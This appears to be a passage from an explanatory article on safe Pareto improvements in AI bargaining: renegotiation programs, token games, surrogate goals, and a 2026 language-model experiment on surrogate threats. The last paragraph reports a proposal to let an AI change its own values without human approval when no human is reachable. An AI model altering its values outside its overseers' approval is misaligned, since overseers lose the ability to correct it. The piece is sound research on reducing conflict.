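Their main result says which outcomes an agent can safely add. Let m = (m1, m2) be the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), the list of each agent's lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, and let u = (u1, u2) be the outcome that the agents' programs would otherwise reach. Agent 1's Pareto meet projection (PMP) of u contains all available outcomes (x, y) for which

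x ≥ max(m1, u1) and y = max(m2, u2).

These outcomes give agent 2 the larger of its PMM payoff and the payoff it would otherwise get. Agent 1 gets at least the larger of its own PMM payoff and the payoff it would otherwise get. In the running example, m is (1, 1). If the agents would otherwise get (0, 0), agent 1's projection runs from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and agent 2's from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so they meet at (1, 1). If the agents would otherwise get (2, 0.8), agent 1 adds the outcomes from (2, 1) to (3, 1), so it no longer risks a payoff of 1.

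Let p1 be any program agent 1 might submit, and let p1* be the same program with the projection added to its set. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about agent 1's beliefs and the selection function,

U1(p1*, p2) ≥ U1(p1, p2)

for every program p2 that agent 1 thinks agent 2 might submit, where U1 is agent 1's payoff. If agent 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts some of them, they are all at least as good for both agents as the original result, so agent 1 can't do worse. Since the inequality holds against each possible opponent, it also holds on average, whatever probabilities agent 1 assigns to them. If both agents add their projections, then

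U1 ≥ m1 and U2 ≥ m2.

Each agent in the running example is therefore sure to get at least 1. Incompatible demands can still waste gains, but at most 2 in total instead of 4. If the agents' demands stay the same and are compatible, this protection does not change how they divide the gains. Macé and colleagues apply the result to mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, they avoid annihilation even if neither yields.

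The first inequality allows ties, and the guarantee depends on how agents break them. Agent 1 might do equally well by adding only its favourite outcome, protocol A. If agent 2 adds only protocol B, the sets still do not overlap and both agents get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that an agent chooses the larger set when both sets give it the same expected payoff. This seems reasonable for an agent that sees no disadvantage in a larger set, but the two inequalities alone do not rule out choosing the smaller one.

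### Why the guarantee stops there

An agent has less reason to add outcomes that give the other side more than the projection does. Suppose agent 2 would accept protocol A, worth 1 to it, and agent 1 now adds the coin toss worth (2, 2). Agent 2 can then remove A from its own set and get 2 instead of 1, which leaves agent 1 worse off. If agent 1 adds only its projection, agent 2 gains nothing by removing A, because every outcome agent 1 has added is worth exactly 1 to agent 2. An agent that expects the other to give in will therefore often refuse to add more than its projection. If both expect this, they end up at (1, 1), although both prefer (2, 2).

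More rounds of renegotiation do not ensure a better result. For a broad class of games that includes the running example, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that for any positive amounts Δ1 and Δ2, however small, and any number of rounds, there are beliefs under which the agents finish with

U1 ≤ m1 + Δ1 and U2 ≤ m2 + Δ2.

These beliefs satisfy the assumptions that the guarantee requires. Each agent might be almost certain that the other will give way once it receives a concession of 0.1. Agent 1 then expects about (2.9, 1.1) and agent 2 expects about (1.1, 2.9). Each concedes a total of 0.1 in small steps, then stops. Their sets overlap in every round and their payoffs keep rising, but they finish no higher than (1.1, 1.1). Agents with less optimistic beliefs may do much better.

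### Opponents that respond badly to the offer

The results require each agent to be certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. When no renegotiation happens, the other program must treat a renegotiation program the same way as the default inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that an agent would do otherwise, since a renegotiation program that finds no match behaves like its default.

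However, the flexible program in the Scheduling Game, read literally, violates this assumption. It gives way only if the other program's text is exactly "always slot 1". If agent 1 puts that text inside a renegotiation program, the whole program no longer matches, so the flexible program names slot 2 and agent 1 gets 0 instead of 3. Agent 2's developer could prevent this by having the flexible program look for the default inside the renegotiation program. But unless agent 1 is sure that the developer has done so, the same belief that made insisting attractive also gives agent 1 a reason not to renegotiate.

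Agent 2 might also accept fewer outcomes because agent 1 has added its projection. The original argument was that agent 2 had no incentive to do this. *Update for readers*, a comment on the LessWrong version of Macé and colleagues' article, calls that argument "pretty questionable" and credits Lukas Finnveden with the objection. The problem is that agent 1 makes the offer unconditionally. Suppose agent 2 can have (2, 2) for certain or hold out for protocol B, and thinks agent 1 will refuse B with probability 0.4. If refusal means (0, 0), holding out is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to agent 2, so it settles for 2. If agent 1 always offers (1, 1) after a refusal, holding out is worth 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, so agent 2 holds out. If agent 1 then refuses B, it gets 1 instead of 2.

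A possible repair is for agent 1 to add its projection only if agent 2 does not become less accommodating in response. In the example, agent 2 would then lose the offer by holding out, so it would settle for (2, 2) again. The comment calls this repair promising but uncertain. DiGiovanni writes that the published algorithm needs reworking and that a conditional offer looks like a straightforward solution but still needs a formal check. Macé and colleagues originally called the assumptions about beliefs mild, but since a July 2026 update their LessWrong article has called them "arguably strong".

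Even a conditional offer discourages tougher demands only if agent 2 responds to the details of agent 1's program. DiGiovanni raises the possibility that agents will deliberately respond only to cruder information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because they fear that responding to details would make them exploitable. An agent that refuses to renegotiate might then make tougher demands of every agent that is willing to renegotiate.

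### What the programs have to check

To renegotiate, a program must first work out what the two defaults would do. This is impossible if each default decides by running the other, because neither ever finishes. The rules for choosing conditional sets can create the same loop, since each rule may depend on the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that all programs halt, as is usual for program games. A time limit would stop the loop, but the developers would have to decide what their programs do when time runs out, and those actions would become the fallback.

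The programs must also recognise each other correctly. If agent 1's program fails to recognise a willing partner, it runs its default and the agents lose only the improvement. If it mistakes an unwilling partner for a willing one, agent 1 can end up worse off than under its default. Suppose both defaults in a Prisoner's Dilemma defect, and agent 2's program appears to accept mutual cooperation but defects. Agent 1 then cooperates alone and gets 0, when its default would have secured 1.

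According to DiGiovanni, agents also need to verify how the other side's commitment would have responded to different commitments, as well as what it does in the present case. Otherwise, agent 1 can't tell whether agent 2 has raised its demands because agent 1 is willing to renegotiate. This verification may be hard outside the idealised setting. Macé and colleagues point out that a "program" could also be instructions to a human representative, and it would be difficult to verify what that person would have done in another situation.

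Agents also need to know each other's payoffs. Agent 1 cannot add outcomes that give agent 2 exactly its PMM payoff without knowing that payoff. Macé and colleagues think an extension to private information would be straightforward, using commitments to disclose information under certain conditions.

Finally, the agents must share a selection function. If their sets overlap at slots 1 and 2 but their programs use different selection rules, they may pick different slots. Even a shared rule can remove the incentive to add outcomes. Suppose the overlap contains (1.2, 1.2) and (2, 0.8), and the rule picks the first. Agent 1 then adds (1.3, 1.2), which is at least as good for both. If this addition caused the rule to switch to (2, 0.8), agent 2 would lose 0.4 and would have reason to object. The guarantee excludes such rules by requiring a transitive selection function. Under this requirement,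 if the agents add only outcomes that are at least as good for both as the current choice, the new choice must also be at least as good for both. A rule that picks the largest total, with a fixed way of breaking ties, meets this requirement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agents have little reason to fight over the rule, even though some rules favour agent 1 and others agent 2. Agents can produce the same result under any rule by narrowing their sets until only that outcome is left in the overlap. An agent that dislikes the rule can therefore adjust its set to bargain as it would have under a different one. The agents still have to choose the same rule, but this is more like agreeing on a programming language than dividing a sum of money. The argument depends on neither agent expecting the other to bargain harder under one rule than under another.

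### Choosing the default and committing first

The improvement is safe only relative to the defaults. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore includes the question of whether an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part, a property he calls participation independence. When agents choose their programs independently, each default is fixed before the other agent's choice can affect it, and a renegotiation program leaves its demands unchanged. An agent may still choose a harsher default because it expects renegotiation to make a clash less harmful. If two agents that would have settled on (2, 2) both choose harsher defaults for this reason and get (1, 1), each gets 1 less than it would have without renegotiation.

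For their guarantee, Macé and colleagues also require that each agent either thinks its own commitment is negligible evidence about what others will commit to, or ignores such evidence. Two copies of the same AI system might not meet this condition. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to reason exactly as it does, it can't hold agent 2's program fixed while comparing its own programs, as the comparison of p1* with p1 requires.

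Suppose instead that agent 1 commits first and agent 2 sees the commitment before choosing. If agent 1 commits to slot 1 with no offer to renegotiate, agent 2 gets 1 by naming slot 1 and 0 by naming any other slot, so it names slot 1 and agent 1 gets 3. If agent 1 also offers slot 3 in case they clash, agent 2 gets 1 whether it gives in or insists. It no longer has a reason to give in, and if it insists, agent 1 gets only 1. Agent 1 therefore prefers to leave out the offer, or to offer a lottery that gives agent 2 slightly less than 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that if the first mover has private information, its decision to offer renegotiation could also reveal some of it.

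DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument does not seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but says this needs a more precise check. In this example, committing first without an offer does not lower the total, because agent 2 sees the commitment in time and gives in. The danger is greater when each agent thinks it is first. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may bind their successors before either finds out. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but it might then worry that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

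## Agreeing on an improvement without agreeing on the default

A renegotiation program works out what both defaults would do before looking for something better. Parties that cannot read each other's plans must guess how the base game would go without an agreement. If their guesses differ too much, they may find no agreement that both consider an improvement.

### When both sides expect to win

Suppose that without an agreement, agents 1 and 2 will each either insist on their favourite protocol or give in. An agent that insists gets 3 if the other gives in and 0 if the other also insists. Each thinks the other will give in with probability 0.8, so each expects 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from insisting. Any protocol or lottery gives the two agents only 4 in total, so none gives both at least 2.4, and both agents insist and get 0.

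Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that an agent may also claim to expect its favourite outcome when it doesn't. If the other side believes the claim, it will offer more. Asking the agents what they expect is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Van Damme and Lang's theorem on private fallbacks shows how hard it is to make a division depend on agents' claims about their fallbacks. Suppose each agent privately knows whether its fallback is worth 1.2 or 1.8, and all four combinations are possible. Nash's formula would give an agent 0.3 more for reporting 1.8 than for reporting 1.2, so both agents would always report 1.8 and the result would always be (2, 2). The theorem implies that the division would not depend on the fallbacks under any other procedure that always ends in an efficient agreement.

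To prove this, van Damme and Lang treat the agents' reports as moves in a game. The payoffs from every efficient agreement add up to 4, so whatever one agent gains through its report, the other loses. Agent 1 therefore has a way of reporting that guarantees it an average payoff of v whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 can likewise guarantee itself 4 − v. With either fallback, an honest agent 1 must get at least v, because otherwise it would switch to the way of reporting that guarantees v. For the same reason, an honest agent 2 must get at least 4 − v. Since their payoffs add up to 4, agent 1 gets exactly v and agent 2 exactly 4 − v with either fallback.

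The proof assumes two agents, a straight frontier, a positive probability for every combination of fallbacks, and an agreement that both agents know is better than failing to agree. The result can fail with three or more agents whose fallbacks are correlated, or on a curved frontier if each agent has at least three possible fallbacks. If the fallbacks are independent, the result holds for any frontier and any number of agents.

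A procedure can respond to private fallbacks if it sometimes lets the talks fail, but this may forfeit much of the gain from agreement. Van Damme and Lang consider parties that can pay each other, have independent fallbacks and want equal expected gains over those fallbacks. Every procedure that equalizes these gains results in disagreement, except possibly when both parties have their worst fallback.

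Even a fixed agreement may be unavailable. Suppose each agent's fallback is worth 1.2 or 2.5, but never 2.5 for both. Agreement is then always better than failure. But a procedure that ends in an efficient agreement whatever the agents report must still give each agent the same expected payoff whether its fallback is worth 1.2 or 2.5. That payoff would have to be at least 2.5 for each agent, or 5 in total, and only 4 is available.

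### Improving every outcome at once

Two agents can both accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) even if they disagree about what would happen without it, because it makes no possible outcome worse for either of them.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), people send representatives to play a game for them. By default, they tell the representatives to do as well as possible in the original game. They can also jointly agree to let the representatives use only some of the actions and to have them value the outcomes differently than the people themselves do.

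As an invented example, suppose two sides each send a negotiator, who can insist or yield and can come armed or unarmed:

| Negotiators' choices | Payoffs if both are armed | Payoffs if both are unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | (−5, −5) | (0, 0) |
| Only side 1 insists | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Only side 2 insists | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Both yield | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

If only one negotiator is armed, that side gets 4 and the other gets −6. Each side therefore does better by arming its negotiator, whatever the other side does, and by default both negotiators are armed. The two sides could instead agree to send unarmed negotiators and instruct them to act as if a clash gave each side −5. The negotiators then face the same decision as before and should make the same choices, but if they clash, each side actually gets 0 instead of −5.

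This reasoning assumes that removing an action that is always worse than another does not change how the players play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the payoff scales. Neither assumption includes a prediction about whether the negotiators will insist, so the two sides don't have to agree about that. The second assumption may be wrong for people, who might behave more boldly when nobody is armed, even if they have the same instructions.

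The negotiators must also follow the altered instructions. A negotiator who values a clash at −5 should insist only if the chance that the other insists is below 1/7, while one who acts on the true payoff of 0 should insist whenever that chance is below 1/2. Each side could therefore gain by secretly giving its negotiator the true payoffs, so each needs a way to check which payoffs the other's negotiator is using.

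Oesterheld himself also pointed out a gap in the argument for accepting the deal. The new instructions are better for both sides than telling the negotiators to pursue the true payoffs, but a side might prefer a third option, such as telling its negotiator always to insist. DiGiovanni and colleagues designed their renegotiation programs partly to try to close this gap, by starting from whatever program an agent would have chosen.

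A LessWrong reader of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk) doubted that smart agents would need safe Pareto improvements, since they could refuse unfair demands some of the time. DiGiovanni replied that this policy deters only an opponent that expects it. If an opponent has already committed itself because it expected a different policy, the agents still need a way to make the conflict less harmful.

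### Token games

When people make their own decisions, nobody can inspect what they care about, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes an agreement that others can check afterwards. The players first play a token game, in which each writes an action on paper and both reveal their papers together. These choices have no direct effect, but the players have already committed to how they will act in the real game after each result. A court can enforce this contract without knowing the players' motives.

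Their later paper illustrates the method with a version of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0 whatever player 1 does. Player 2 always gets at least 1 by swerving, so it would never concede on its own. But conceding produces the largest total, and the players can use it if player 1 pays some of the 8 back:

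| Choices | Original payoffs | Token-game payoffs | What the players do after this token result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) | Both dare with probability 5/12, both swerve otherwise |
| Only player 1 dares | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 4 |

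Every original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. The crash improves from −9 to −2 for each player, and no payoff gets worse. The strategic structure also stays the same. In the original game, daring is worthwhile if the probability q that the other player dares satisfies

−9q + 5(1 − q) > q + 3(1 − q),

which means that q is below 1/6. In the token game, the condition is

−2q + 5(1 − q) > 3q + 4(1 − q),

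which again gives q below 1/6. Someone who would have dared in the original game therefore has the same reason to dare in the token game.

If the players softened the crash to −2 and left the other payoffs alone, they would have reason to dare whenever q was below 2/5. In the equilibrium in which both choose at random, each would dare with probability 2/5 instead of 1/6. The average payoff would fall from about 2.67 to 2.2, even though the only change was to make the crash less bad. In the token game, the average payoff rises to about 3.83. The token game also makes swerving more attractive, which prevents the extra daring.

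This requirement limits how mild the crash can become. If both players' payoffs change from v to mv + b, a player who dares alone must still get at least 5, so 5m + b ≥ 5. The new payoffs replacing 5 and 1 must total at most the available 8, so 6m + 2b ≤ 8. Together, these conditions require m to be at least 0.5 and the crash payoff, −9m + b, to be at most −2. The players could easily avoid the crash altogether after both have dared, but planning to do so would make daring less risky.

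Without the option to concede, every outcome of this Chicken game except the crash has a total payoff of 6, so payments between the players can't improve the outcome without changing the game's structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a security to an outsider. If both players dare in the token game, they swerve in reality and each pays the outsider 12, which leaves each with 3 − 12 = −9, as in a crash. Nobody crashes, but daring is as risky for the players as before. If the outsider expects each player to dare with probability 1/6, the expected value of the combined payment of 24 is 24 × (1/6)² = 2/3. If the security sells for that amount, each player receives 1/3 in advance.

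The sale must not affect how the players act. They can't make other commitments before it, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must not influence their choices. The players must not learn the price until they have acted, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks a clash is.

### Choosing among improvements

To find out how often these methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions, 350,000 in all, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then searched each game for several kinds of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In the simplest kind, the players agree on a single plan that is at least as good for both as every outcome they might otherwise reach.

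When several SPIs exist, the players have to choose one, which is a new bargaining problem. Its disagreement point is the base game, played as it would have been without any SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how difficult this problem was. The last two columns cover only games in which both players could gain but preferred different SPIs. They show how much of its largest possible gain a player got on average:

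| Method | Games with an SPI | Only one player can gain | Both can gain but prefer different SPIs | Share of largest gain under the other's favourite | Share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% | 14% | 67% |
| Single plan with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 5.4% | 10% | 55% |
| Altered instructions to representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 46% | 82% |
| Altered instructions with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 7.4% | 7% | 54% |
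| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% | 9% | 62% |

Token games with payments produced an SPI in nearly half of the games, far more than any other method in the table. One reason is that they can work even when no action is always worse than another, as is common in large random games. But in about 71 percent of the games where they worked, only one player could gain. The other would lose nothing by agreeing but would have no reason to agree without a share of the gain.

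Payments also made the players' interests conflict more, because every unit that one receives comes from the other. In the Chicken example, a different token game adds 2 to each of player 1's payoffs and leaves player 2's unchanged, and another does the reverse. If the players can't agree on a token game, they play the original game and risk the crash at −9. As with mismatched renegotiation proposals, the players still have a dispute, now over which token game to use, but a player that accepts the other's choice does no worse than it would have done in the base game.

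The figures are a rough guide to real conflicts because they come from games with random payoffs. To value each SPI, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assumed that all the outcomes the players might reach by default were equally likely. Real players would have private expectations about these outcomes and could again misstate them to get the SPI they prefer.

### Redirecting a threat

The table does not cover deliberate threats like those in Nash's 1953 game. One remedy is a surrogate goal, an additional goal that an owner gives its AI agent so that others threaten something the owner doesn't care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

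Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent leaves a market. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat would cost her the same to carry out and is just as likely to make the agent give in, but carrying it out would not harm Bob's business.

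In the running example, agent 1's threat makes the disagreement point (−1, −3) and the agreement (3, 1). Suppose agent 2's owner gives agent 2 a surrogate goal, so that it counts it as a loss of 3 when agent 1 destroys one unit of agent 1's own payoff. Agent 2 still bargains as if failure meant (−1, −3), so the agreement is still (3, 1). If the talks fail, however, the threat no longer harms agent 2's owner. The real payoffs are then (−1, 0), and the joint loss relative to agreement is 5 instead of 8.

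Alice must believe that Bob's agent really cares about the burned money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both threats have the same downside for her and the same effect. Bob could give her a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But if she didn't understand the arrangement, he would only have changed how his agent responds to ordinary threats.

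### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to a surrogate threat as they would to the original one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its directory. Depending on the version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours or to burn the money that spreading them would cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, which the model should ignore.

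They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to give the same responses to surrogate threats as to the original ones.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding original threat and respond to the translation, each in a separate conversation.
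- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The three-step procedure uses separate conversations, so the model that makes the decision receives only the translated threat. This matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless to its user.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are old models by 2026 standards, and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure came close, and the single prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

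Oesterheld and colleagues tested for side effects with 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A surrogate goal should not make a model more protective of money in these cases. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it did not. On tests of general ability, the single prompt made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse, mostly because it refused to answer more often, but did not affect GPT-4. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these tests. The three-step procedure did best overall because it was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and had fewer side effects.

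GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step results for that model cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Oesterheld and colleagues also had to adjust the basic instructions before testing, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones. The models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart. A real target might call the police or run its own advertisements, and the equivalent response to a threat to burn money is less clear. The experiment also had no live opponent who had to trust the surrogate goal and choose which threat to make.

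### Whether a milder fallback leads to higher demands

A surrogate goal leaves agent 2's bargaining behaviour unchanged only if agent 2's owner doesn't adjust that behaviour to the milder fallback. A failure lowers the owner's payoff from 1 to −3 without the surrogate goal, but only to 0 with it, so the owner can risk having agent 2 demand more. Agent 1 still loses 4 if the talks fail, so it gains nothing from the surrogate goal and would suffer from more frequent failures. If agent 1 foresees this, it may ignore the surrogate goal and threaten agent 2's real interests.

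More failures can also cancel out the overall benefit. If talks fail 10% of the time, the agents together lose an average of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 under the original threat. With the surrogate goal, their average loss exceeds 0.8 once talks fail more than 16% of the time.

DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The same danger applies to other SPIs. For example, agents may choose harsher defaults when they expect to renegotiate. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to take part in an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. He proposes two ways to make this condition precise.

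Participation independence, familiar from renegotiation programs, holds if agent 2's program demands the same payoff, say 2, whether agent 1 threatens the surrogate or the real target. Foreknowledge independence concerns what agent 2's owner believed when writing the program. Suppose the owner chose to demand 2 because it expected agent 1 to threaten the surrogate, and would have demanded only 1.5 otherwise. The program still demands 2 whichever target agent 1 threatens, but it violates foreknowledge independence because the owner's expectation raised the demand.

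It is unclear which condition the other side would insist on. Participation independence alone would let an owner raise its demands in advance, which is the behaviour the other side fears. Foreknowledge independence rules this out but seems harder to verify. Agent 1 can read in agent 2's code whether the demand depends on participation, but it can't tell from the code what the owner would have written with different expectations. DiGiovanni calls the definitions provisional and considers it an open question what AI developers would have to do to satisfy either one.

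The order of decisions may matter too. If agent 2 receives its surrogate goal before choosing its demands, it treats a carried-out surrogate threat as a real loss and has no reason to demand more than before. If the owner fixes the demands first, it may demand more because it knows that a later failure will harm only something it doesn't care about. If foreknowledge independence is necessary, developers may therefore have to give agents surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments. Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, which stops the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a conflict when no human is left to ask. He suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach anyone.
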